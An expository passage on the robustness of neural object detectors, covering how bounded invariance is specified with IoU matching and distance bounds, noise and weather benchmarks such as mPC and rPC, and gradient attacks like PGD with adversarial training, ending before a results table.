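# Robustness of Neural Object Detectors as Invariance Within a Distance Bound

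## What a detector outputs, and how the requirement is written

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "car" or "runway") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It consists of a neural network and some short, ordinary code that cleans up the network's raw output. Engineers use detectors in driving, robotics and surveillance, and researchers are experimenting with using them to find the runway from an approaching aircraft.

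Neural networks that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on others that look the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and co-authors drew attention to this in 2013 with pairs of images that people could not tell apart but that a classifier (a network that gives the whole image a single label) put in different classes. Detectors have the same weakness. One response is to require that the detections stay the same for every image within a chosen distance of a given one, and then try to prove that the detector meets this requirement. This wording leaves open how distance is measured, what counts as the same, and what the detections are compared with.

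### From pixels to boxes

A colour image of height H and width W is a list of 3 × H × W numbers. Networks trained to turn these numbers directly into the coordinates of one box perform poorly, as Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) note in *IoUCert*. Modern detectors instead predict a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, most of which cover nothing of interest, and post-processing picks out the good ones. YOLO is the family of fast detectors that industry deploys most widely. In its 2026 version, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one of the two output branches produces 8,400 candidates per image.

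Many detectors build their candidates from anchor boxes, which are fixed boxes of various shapes and sizes spread over the image. For each anchor the network outputs four offsets, a score for each class and often an "objectness" score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all. Code then converts the offsets into a box. In SSD, an anchor-based detector, an anchor with centre $p_x$ and width $p_w$ becomes a box with centre $c_x$ and width $w$:

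$$c_x = p_x + v_1\, p_w\, o_x, \qquad w = p_w\, e^{v_2 o_w}$$

Here $o_x$ and $o_w$ are offsets from the network, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are preset constants. The vertical centre and the height are computed the same way. YOLOv2 also uses an exponential for the size, so raising the width offset by 0.1 makes the box about 10% wider. It passes the centre offsets through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. These functions are easy to compute when the detector runs, but they complicate a proof, which has to account for a whole range of possible offsets at once.

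Many detectors use anchors, but not all. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts detectors by whether they use anchors and by whether they work in one stage or two. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then refines and classifies them.

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a preset limit, and repeats on the remaining boxes (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*). Detectors usually run NMS separately for each class, and they also drop boxes with low scores. For their SSD model, Brückner and colleagues set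 the overlap limit to 0.5 and the minimum score to 0.15.

Post-processing can make the final list of detections jump even where the network's raw outputs change smoothly. With a cut-off of 0.15, a candidate whose score falls from 0.151 to 0.149 drops out of the list. If two overlapping candidates score 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order and switch the output from one box to the other.

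Jocher and colleagues say that most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS. YOLO26's default branch does not, and it outputs at most 300 detections. Its other branch, which has 8,400 candidates, still needs NMS and is typically slightly more accurate. Dropping NMS removes one source of jumps, but the user still has to choose a minimum score for accepting detections.

### Overlap and accuracy

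Two boxes rarely coincide exactly, so detection research needs a measure of how nearly they do. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes A and B share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Researchers count two boxes as the same detection if their IoU is at least a threshold τ, often 0.5.

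The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), depends on this threshold. For each class, the detections on all test images are ranked from most to least confident. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a true object of that class by at least τ and no higher-ranked detection has already been matched to that object. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision condenses the precision at all levels of recall into one number, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for a further average over several thresholds, while Brückner and colleagues write mAP0.5 for the score at τ = 0.5 and mAP0.5:0.95 for the average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. One of the small YOLOv3 models that Brückner's group trained on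 runway images reaches 86.59% on mAP0.5 but only 40.90% on mAP0.5:0.95, because it finds most runways but draws many of the boxes loosely.

### How far apart two images are

To speak of all images "near" a given one, we need a number for the difference between two images x and x′. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, so that one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Two distances are in common use:

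$$\ell_\infty(x,x') = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|, \qquad \ell_2(x,x') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one pixel value, however many values change. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows as more values change. The same two alterations can therefore rank in opposite order under the two distances. For example, a 640 × 640 image with three colour channels has 1,228,800 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by one grey level is invisible and gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.004 and an ℓ2 distance of about 4.3. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both.

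The distance bound ε is the largest distance the requirement covers, and the perturbation set contains all the images within it. Even the smallest useful bound, ε = 1/255 in the ℓ∞ distance, lets each value stay the same, rise by one level or fall by one level. This gives up to 3 to the power 1,228,800 different 8-bit images, a number with roughly 586,000 digits. Nobody can run the detector on all of them, so a claim about the whole set needs another kind of argument.

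### Writing the requirement

Let F(x′) be the list of detections on the image x′ after post-processing, and let R be a reference list, which for the moment can be any list of boxes with classes. The requirement for one image x is then

$$\text{for every } x' \in [0,1]^n \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon: \quad F(x') \text{ matches } R$$

where n is the number of pixel values and d is the chosen distance.

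Two boxes match if they have the same class and an IoU of at least τ. *ODPure* (2026), a study of how to remove hidden triggers from detectors, gives this rule, which is the usual one. For whole lists, the strict version requires a one-to-one pairing between detections and reference boxes, with no box left over in either list and every pair satisfying the rule. A missed object, an invented object, a wrong class or a box that has moved too far violates this requirement. The rule does not use the confidence score, which affects the result only through post-processing, where it determines which boxes are kept.

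The pairing has to be one-to-one because looser conditions miss some errors. In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) count an image as free of missed objects if there are at least as many detections as true objects and every true object has some detection that overlaps it by more than τ. Suppose two people stand so close together that one box overlaps both by more than τ, and the detector puts its second box on empty pavement. The condition holds, although one person has no box of her own. A separate condition for invented objects catches the stray box. But with three objects, both conditions can hold even when no one-to-one pairing exists: one detection overlaps two of the objects, and the other two detections overlap only the third. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that users instruct in words, uses one-to-one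 matching at an IoU of 0.5 so that two predictions cannot count for the same object. It varies the wording of the instruction rather than the pixels, but it also has to compare two lists of boxes.

A fixed τ is much stricter for small objects than for large ones. If a box of 10 × 10 pixels moves 2 pixels across and 2 down, the old and new boxes share 64 pixels and together cover 136, so the IoU is 0.47 and the match fails at τ = 0.5. The same shift leaves a box of 100 × 100 pixels with an IoU of 0.92. A square box can move diagonally by about 18% of its side in each direction before its IoU falls below 0.5. Wang and colleagues made the same point with boxes of 6 × 6 and 36 × 36 pixels, where a diagonal shift of 4 pixels leaves the smaller box with an IoU of 0.06 and the larger with 0.65. Objects in the aerial dataset they used average 12.8 pixels, against 99.5 in MS COCO, a standard collection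 of everyday photographs. A shift of two or three pixels can therefore break a match for a typical aerial object. The same will hold for a pedestrian far down the road, and a requirement that covers every object in view can fail because of that one small box.

Two boxes can both match a reference box by IoU without matching each other. Suppose the reference box is 10 pixels wide. A copy shifted 3 pixels to the left shares 7 of the 13 pixel columns that the two boxes cover together, which gives an IoU of 0.54, so they match. A copy shifted 3 pixels to the right also matches the reference. But the two shifted copies share only 4 of 16 columns, which gives an IoU of 0.25, so they do not match each other. The requirement therefore allows a tolerance around the reference detection, and two images in the perturbation set can both satisfy it even if their detections do not match each other.

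The requirement depends on the choice of distance, the bound ε and the threshold τ, so the claim that a detector "is robust" has no definite meaning unless it specifies all three. A proof for one setting carries over to a smaller ε, because the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one. For a single reference box, it also carries over to a lower τ. It does not carry over to a larger ε or a higher τ.

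### Two references

If the list R is the detector's own output on the original image, the requirement is bounded invariance. If R instead lists the objects actually in the image, the requirement is correctness under perturbation.

Research on classifiers settled the vocabulary for this distinction. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use. All three look at the classifier's label for the altered image, but one compares it with the classifier's label for the original image, another with the true label of the original image, and the third with the true label of the altered image. In principle the third comparison matters most, because only it always identifies a real mistake. Researchers can rarely measure it, however, because nobody has labelled the altered images (*Statistically Robust Neural Network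 Classification*, 2019). In the literature on detectors, correctness under perturbation is therefore judged against the true objects of the original image, on the assumption that the change has neither removed nor added any.

For classifiers, the three definitions coincide under two assumptions that Diochnos and colleagues state: the classifier is right about the original image, and no change within the bound alters the true label. These assumptions are not enough for detectors, because two boxes can match without being identical. With an IoU threshold of τ = 0.5, suppose the detector's box on the original image x has an IoU of 0.54 with the true box, which counts as correct, and its box on the altered image x′ has an IoU of 0.54 with the first box, which counts as unchanged. The box on x′ may still have an IoU of only 0.25 with the true box, so a detector can be correct on x and invariant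 around x but wrong at x′.

A stricter threshold closes the gap. The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, and it follows that

$$\text{IoU}(A,C) \ge \text{IoU}(A,B) + \text{IoU}(B,C) - 1$$

If the original detection overlaps the true box by 0.9, invariance at a threshold of 0.6 guarantees correctness at 0.5. If it overlaps by 0.54, the same guarantee requires invariance at 0.96, which means the detected box can hardly move.

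Bounded invariance needs no labels, so the requirement can be stated for any image, including a newly captured one. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) takes this approach, using the detector's boxes on the clean video frame as the "ground truth" for the attacked frame. However, a detector that misses a cyclist in every image of the perturbation set satisfies the requirement, and a detector that never outputs anything satisfies it for every image. Requiring correctness under perturbation rules out such cases but needs hand-made annotations. That requirement also fails automatically on any image the detector already gets wrong, which is why Brückner and colleagues run their proofs only on images with correct detections. Their results therefore describe robustness only on those images, and the ordinary accuracy score is needed to show how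 common they are.

### Robustness as a specification

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, put many such requirements into one form. They borrow it from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. A verification problem has a system, an environment in which it operates, and a specification it must meet there. In their scheme, the network is the system, the attacker is the environment, and robustness is the specification.

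The definition takes the attacker's side. Given an image x, find an image x* that meets three constraints:

1. x* belongs to a set of admissible inputs.
2. The distance μ(x, x*) satisfies a constraint with a parameter α, typically μ(x, x*) ≤ α.
3. The model's behaviour on x* differs from its behaviour on x in a specified way, by at least an amount β.

If such an x* exists, the model has failed for x. Verifying robustness means showing that none exists. Dreossi and colleagues wrote this for models that predict a label, but it applies unchanged to detectors. For a detector, the admissible inputs are the images with all values between 0 and 1, μ is the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance, α is ε, and the specified difference in behaviour is that the detections on x* no longer match the reference list at threshold τ.

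Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to see how different lines of work relate. One can fix the behaviour and look for the smallest α at which a failure exists. This α is the exact margin of the image, and the requirement holds for every ε below it. One can instead fix α and look for the largest β, which is the worst that can happen within the bound. For a detector, this can be the lowest IoU that any allowed change produces, which verifiers for detectors try to bound from below. The attack of Szegedy and co-authors is of the first type, with the ℓ2 distance and a chosen wrong label. The widely used method of Aleksander Madry and co-authors is of the second, with the ℓ∞ distance and the model's training loss as the measure of damage. One can also change the first constraint to allow only brightness changes or a patch that covers part of the scene, or replace μ with a measure of what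 the two images mean to a viewer.

The definition is local, meaning it concerns one image x. A proof for one frame of a video covers the next frame only if that frame lies within the bound. Studies therefore verify a sample of images and report the share for which the requirement holds.

### How strong a claim, and what a verifier can settle

The requirement above must hold for every image in the perturbation set. A weaker version requires only that, when x′ is drawn at random from the set, the detections match the reference with a probability of, say, at least 99.9%. This version also requires choosing a distribution to draw from, and it is only as relevant as that distribution. Random draws may be a fair model of sensor noise, but an attacker does not draw at random. If failures make up a billionth of the set, a million random trials will almost certainly find none, while a search that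 follows the network's gradients may reach one in a few dozen steps. A still weaker claim is that average accuracy, measured as mAP on a collection of altered images, stays above some value. Benchmarks for noise and weather report this measure, which allows any number of individual detections to vanish as long as the average stays above that value.

Only the claim about every image requires a proof, and a program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false requirement as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether the requirement is true or false for every query it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Users want a sound verifier that seldom gives that answer.

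The answer "unknown" comes from approximation. For each quantity inside the network, many verifiers compute an interval guaranteed to contain every value the quantity can take over the perturbation set. These intervals are usually wider than necessary, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Suppose the lowest IoU that any allowed change can produce is 0.56, but the intervals guarantee only that the IoU is at least 0.45. With τ = 0.5, the detector meets the requirement, but the verifier cannot prove this from its bound. It answers "unknown" because "robust" would be unsound without a proof and "not robust" would be false.

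The usual remedy is to split the problem into smaller cases, compute tighter intervals for each, and keep splitting until every case has an answer. Brückner and colleagues prove that their method is complete when combined with such splitting, meaning that it answers every query given enough time. They allow 1,800 seconds per query, however, and if a complete verifier reaches its time limit, the query remains unresolved, just as it does when an incomplete verifier cannot decide it.

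## Noise and weather benchmarks: average accuracy on degraded images

A claim about a detector's average accuracy on altered images doesn't need a proof, because researchers can test it by running the detector on a collection of such images. The method came from research on classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with common kinds of damage, and distinguished it from tests of "worst-case adversarial perturbations". Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the method to detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. The detectors they tested are now old, but researchers still score robustness in much the same way.

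### The corruption benchmark of 2019

Michaelis and colleagues took fifteen natural corruptions from ImageNet-C and adapted the code to photographs of any shape. The corruptions include Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; four kinds of blur; snow, frost, fog and brightness; and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five severities, so every test photograph yields 75 altered copies. The photographs come from three standard datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO for everyday scenes and Cityscapes for street scenes. Entrants may not train on the fifteen corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on damage absent from the training data. Four other corruptions are available for tuning.

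Let $P_{c,s}$ be the detector's accuracy on the test set after corruption c at severity s. The benchmark's two scores are the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

For PASCAL VOC, P is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For the other two datasets, it is mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table shows Faster R-CNN's results after three kinds of training. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then mPC, then rPC in brackets.

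| Dataset | Ordinary training images | Stylised training images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 → 48.6 (60.4%) | 68.0 → 50.0 (73.5%) | 80.4 → 56.2 (69.9%) |
| MS COCO | 36.3 → 18.2 (50.2%) | 21.5 → 14.1 (65.6%) | 34.6 → 20.4 (58.9%) |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 → 12.2 (33.4%) | 28.5 → 14.7 (51.5%) | 36.3 → 17.2 (47.4%) |

With ordinary training, the detector lost between two fifths and two thirds of its accuracy on degraded images. The loss was worst on Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues link to the dataset's many small objects. The PASCAL figure looks better partly because its score uses only the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5.

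Stylised images are training photographs repainted with the textures of randomly chosen paintings, which pushes the network to rely less on texture. Adding them to the ordinary photographs raised mPC on all three datasets and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.7 points. Training on stylised images alone shows that rPC can be misleading by itself. On MS COCO, it raised rPC from 50.2% to 65.6%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 18.2 to 14.1. The ratio rose because accuracy on clean images fell by a larger proportion.

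The ratio, rPC, can also improve when corruption lowers accuracy by the same number of points. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four increasingly powerful backbones (the backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into general-purpose features). Accuracy on clean COCO images rose from 36.3 to 41.3, and every version lost about 18 points to corruption. Since 18 points is a smaller share of 41.3 than of 36.3, rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. The benchmark ranks entries by mPC, which avoids both problems.

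It was harder to establish whether artificial corruptions predict behaviour in real weather. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, a detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. These losses are mild, but many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. On Cityscapes images with carefully simulated fog, the standard model fell from 36.4 to 18.7 at the highest density, while the model trained on both kinds of image fell only to 26.2. Training that helped on the artificial corruptions also helped in all these tests, which is decent evidence of a connection, though the gains on real rain and snow were below one point.

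### Noise and weather studies of 2026

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects the user names. They degraded images with camera-motion blur, simulated heat shimmer, and pixelation, which they produced by shrinking images and enlarging them again. Each step up in severity halved the width and height of the shrunken image. They scored each corruption by dividing accuracy on the corrupted images by accuracy on the clean ones, which is rPC for a single corruption.

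The detectors differed widely in how much accuracy they kept on pixelated COCO images. The smallest YOLO-World model fell from 37.5 to 5.3 mAP, keeping 14% of its accuracy, while one of the large GLEE models fell from 50.8 to 44.7, keeping 88%. Detectors with similar backbones mostly kept similar shares, regardless of the rest of their design. Mentioning the low resolution in the text prompt made little difference.

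Robustness also depends on what the image contains. Detectors were much more robust to noise on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on objects of at most 32 × 32. Robustness was very high on images with a single object, began to fall above three objects, and levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects had hardly any effect, which surprised Pathak and colleagues. They grouped the images by one factor at a time, and crowded images tend to contain smaller objects, so object size may explain part of the effect of object count.

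A benchmark's score therefore depends on which images it contains. On ODinW-13, a group of thirteen small datasets, the detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy under heavy pixelation, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with about 42% in COCO, and about half of its images show a single object, compared with 12% in COCO. A developer who tested only on ODinW-13 would overestimate the detector's robustness.

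In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used images of real weather instead of simulated damage. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without further training on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. The classes were car, bus, truck and person. Their "Drop" is the percentage of clear-weather mAP lost in one condition, with any gain counted as zero. Their Weather Robustness Index (WRI) is the average mAP over the four conditions divided by the clear-weather mAP.

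| Detector | Clear mAP | Average mAP on ACDC | Fog drop | Rain drop | Snow drop | Night drop | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 0.726 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 0.748 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 0.747 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 0.804 |
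| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 0.686 |

Night reduced accuracy by far the most, and fog hardly reduced it at all. Faster R-CNN has the best index, but YOLO11m is more accurate in bad weather, so choosing by the index would mean getting the worse detector for these roads. DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached only 0.28 even in clear weather. It may have come last as much because of unsuitable training settings as because of the weather.

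The clear and bad-weather images also differ in more than weather, because they come from different datasets with different roads and a different mix of objects. Some of the groups are very small. The foggy images contain 23 buses, and the night images contain 22 trucks, of which each of the three YOLO models found five. The 91% drop that Mahin and colleagues report for YOLO11m on trucks at night is based on those 22 trucks.

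### Averages and the requirement for every image

An accuracy benchmark averages over a sample of degraded images, while bounded invariance covers every image in the perturbation set of one photograph. The corrupted version of COCO's usual 5,000-image test set has 375,000 images, each made with one draw of the noise or one pattern of snow. Losing one of the roughly 37,000 objects in COCO's test images will usually leave the reported mAP unchanged, but a single violation anywhere in the perturbation set makes bounded invariance false.

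Changes can also cancel out in an average. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's mAP rose slightly between clear weather and fog, from 0.682 to 0.688, so its fog drop is recorded as zero. But its score for people fell from 0.639 to 0.573. Better scores for buses and trucks made up the difference, since mAP gives each class equal weight and the 23 buses counted as much as the 238 people. The same can happen within a class. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians on clean images, then on noisy images misses 20 of those and finds the 20 it missed before. It still finds 80, but its answer has changed for 40 people. Bounded invariance would fail on every image in which one of those changes occurred.

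mAP can also fall while the requirement holds. Noise may lower the confidence scores of correct detections until they rank below some false ones, which reduces mAP. But if every score stays above the cut-off and the boxes stay in place, the output list still matches the original.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread over photographs. A classifier that is right on 90% of noisy images might fail on every noisy version of one photograph in ten, or on one noisy version in ten of every photograph. The requirement could still hold for nine photographs in ten in the first case, but it holds for none in the second if the perturbation set includes the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) measured the failure probability separately for each test image in CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs. Even networks trained on noise made many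 errors on noisy versions of most images, which is closer to the second case. These results are for classifiers, and mPC can't show whether detectors behave the same way.

The gap widens when an image contains several objects. If each of ten detections independently has a 95% chance of surviving a given change, the chance that all ten survive is only about 60%. Most of the ten would usually still count as correct on a benchmark, but the strict one-to-one requirement fails if even one is lost.

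Some benchmarks do measure change. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a sequence of slightly altered frames. Its score builds on the "flip probability", which *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) defines as

$$\text{FP}_p = \Pr_{x\sim p}\big(f(x_t) \ne f(x_{t-1})\big)$$

where f(x_t) is the classifier's label for frame t and p is the type of change. The comparison needs no true labels, as with bounded invariance. One could score detectors similarly by the share of altered images on which the output list still matches the original list. This would stop gains and losses from cancelling, but it would still be an average over sampled images, and random noise rarely finds the worst case.

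A detector that outputs nothing is perfectly invariant, but its mAP is zero. Relative scores can also make a poor detector look good. Pathak and colleagues included a version of the detector FIBER that its developers had retrained to find objects from short descriptions. On COCO it scored only 15.5 mAP on clean images and 10.9 on pixelated ones, keeping 70% of its accuracy. The original FIBER fell from 49.5 to 30.8, keeping only 62%. Pathak and colleagues call such relative scores "abnormally high", since predictions that are close to random stay close to random when noise is added.

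High accuracy and invariance do not imply each other. Accuracy tests have one large practical advantage, because they work for conditions that nobody can define as a set. Mahin and colleagues could test night driving because they had labelled night images. Bounded invariance covers only altered copies of an original image x. A night photograph is not an altered copy of a daytime photograph of the same street, because the cars and people will have moved.

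### How far noise moves an image

Benchmarks and proofs also work at very different distances. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value. The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, in which the lowest severity has a standard deviation of 0.08 for images more than 64 pixels wide. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values, and the average squared change of each is 0.08², so the ℓ2 distance is

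$$\ell_2 \approx \sqrt{1{,}228{,}800 \times 0.08^2} = 0.08 \times 1108.5 \approx 89$$

The code then clips values to the range from 0 to 1, which shortens the distance a little. Because the image has over a million values, almost every draw gives a distance between 88.5 and 88.9 before clipping. By comparison, shifting the whole image by one grey level gives a distance of 4.3. At the highest severity, the standard deviation is 0.38 and the distance before clipping is about 421.

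A working detector should not be invariant throughout a ball of radius ε = 89, because that ball contains far more than noise. The allowed squared change, about 7,860, is enough to turn a black square of 51 × 51 pixels white. If a person in the image differs from the background by 0.3 in each value, it is also enough to replace a region of 170 × 170 pixels with background. The ball around a street scene would then include the same scene without the pedestrian, and a detector that still reported her would be wrong.

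The ℓ∞ distance is no better suited. The largest of 1.2 million Gaussian draws will be about five standard deviations, so the ℓ∞ distance is roughly 0.4, or 100 grey levels. If a photograph's values all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a ball of radius 0.4 around it contains a uniform mid-grey image. At radius 0.5, the ball around every photograph contains that image. A detector that was invariant within this radius of every photograph would have to return the same detections for each one as for plain grey, so its output would be practically the same for every image.

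A small ball excludes even the mildest Gaussian noise in the code. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 and changes about 96% of the values by more than one grey level, so a proof for ε = 1/255 in ℓ∞ does not cover it.

### Fog, snow and the severity scale

Fog changes nearly every pixel, and changes neighbouring pixels together. The code in yamle generates a random cloud pattern m with values between 0 and 1, adds it to the image with weight c and rescales the result. For an image whose brightest value is 1, this amounts to

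$$x' = x + \frac{c}{1+c}\,(m - x)$$

At the lowest severity c is 1.5, so the result is 40% photograph and 60% cloud. A black pixel under the brightest part of the cloud rises to 0.6. If the root-mean-square difference between the photograph and the cloud pattern is 0.3, the ℓ2 distance from the photograph to the result is about 200. Edges and outlines remain at reduced contrast, and a person can often still read the scene. But a ball of radius 200 in ℓ2, or of radius 0.6 in ℓ∞, again includes images with the objects painted out.

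To simulate snow, the same code first whitens the scene, which raises a black pixel by 0.1 at the lowest severity, and then adds blurred bright streaks. The whitening makes the ℓ2 distance large because it affects many pixels. The streaks increase the ℓ∞ distance wherever they cross something dark. As with fog, the change has a specific pattern, whereas a ball includes every pattern of the same size.

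Michaelis and colleagues tested whether distance predicts damage by comparing rPC, for each corruption of PASCAL VOC, with the root mean square change in pixel values, which is proportional to the ℓ2 distance for images of a fixed size. The correlation was +0.45, so corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to do less harm. This could be chance, since there were only fifteen corruption types, but a distance bound would suggest the opposite. Fog and brightness change the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and does great damage. A measure of perceived similarity did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction, and measures based on what people can see may suit such changes better than ℓ2.

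Benchmarks use a severity scale instead of a distance, with a list of settings for each corruption. For Gaussian noise the setting is the standard deviation, and for brightness it is the amount added, from 0.1 to 0.5. For fog, severities 3 and 4 use the same weight, c = 2.5, and differ only in the cloud pattern, which is rougher at severity 4. The scale orders versions of the same corruption from 1 to 5, but it does not make fog at severity 3 comparable with noise at severity 3. The settings can also depend on image size. In yamle, the lowest severity of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 for images of up to 64 pixels and 0.08 for larger ones.

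*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, divides a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption, so fog doesn't dominate the average merely because it is harder than brightness. Michaelis and colleagues take the plain mean, so their mPC depends on how harsh the settings for each corruption are.

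A severity setting can still define a perturbation set that a proof could use. For example, one can fix a cloud pattern, vary its weight c from 0 to 1.5, and require the detections to match at every weight. The altered images then form a line from the clear photograph to the foggy one, and none of them has a pedestrian erased by hand. Such a proof would cover only that cloud pattern, and the effect of real fog depends on each object's distance from the camera, which the photograph does not record. The simulated fog on Cityscapes includes this effect. At its highest density, 0.02 per metre, about 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away gets through, compared with about 82% from one at 10 metres. Defining a perturbation set for this kind of fog requires a depth for every pixel.

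## Gradient attacks on detectors: searching for a violation within the bound

Adding random noise rarely produces the worst image in a perturbation set, but a search that follows the network's gradients does far better. The gradient of a function of the image lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the function changes as that value rises. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

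### Climbing a loss inside the ball

The attacker first picks a loss L, a number that rises as the detector's output gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random image within distance ε of x and repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

Each step raises every pixel value with a positive gradient by α and lowers every value with a negative gradient by α. The projection Π then brings the image back into the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ distance, Π clips each value to the nearest one that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) uses ten steps with α = ε/4, so at ε = 8/255 each step moves a value by two grey levels.

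PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the ℓ∞ ball limits each entry of the change separately. If the gradient has entries $g_i$, a small change δ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. When no entry of δ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest if every entry has size α and the sign of $g_i$. In a 300 × 300 colour image with 270,000 values and gradient entries of equal size, such a change raises the loss about 520 times as much as a typical change with random signs, whose effects mostly cancel. The estimate holds only close to the current image, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

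### Several losses to attack

The score cut-off and NMS give no useful gradient because they either keep a box or drop it. Attackers therefore usually compute the loss on the raw candidates, then run the complete detector to see whether its final list has changed. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the output on the altered image differs from the output on the original, for example because a box has disappeared or a new one has appeared. This is the same as a violation of bounded invariance, apart from the tolerance on overlap.

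A detector's training loss usually has separate terms for the class, the objectness score and the box position, and an attacker can use any of them. Lowering the objectness scores makes the detector miss objects, and raising them makes it report objects that aren't there. Other attacks push the class scores towards a wrong label or move the boxes away from their objects. Daedalus, one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues survey, raises confidence scores and reduces the overlap between candidate boxes, so NMS deletes fewer of them and many false boxes remain in the output.

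In 2017, Cihang Xie and co-authors published Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks on detectors. It uses only the class scores, pushing many candidate regions towards wrong labels at once. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang found that a single-step attack on the class loss also lowered the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, and that one on the box loss also lowered classification accuracy. Both outputs come from the same backbone, so disturbing its features harms both.

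### Training against the attack

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the result. Formally, it looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst image in the perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(x', y; \theta)\Big]$$

Here y denotes the true objects in x. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, so an attack is used to approximate it.

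Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the class loss and the box loss differ in size and often in direction, so a step that follows their sum may not increase either loss effectively. During training, they instead take one step of size ε from each image to increase the class loss and, separately, one to increase the box loss. They then train on whichever of the two resulting images has the higher total loss.

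They trained SSD this way on about 16,000 PASCAL VOC photographs, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8 grey levels out of 255. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. RAP uses both class and box losses to attack region proposals.

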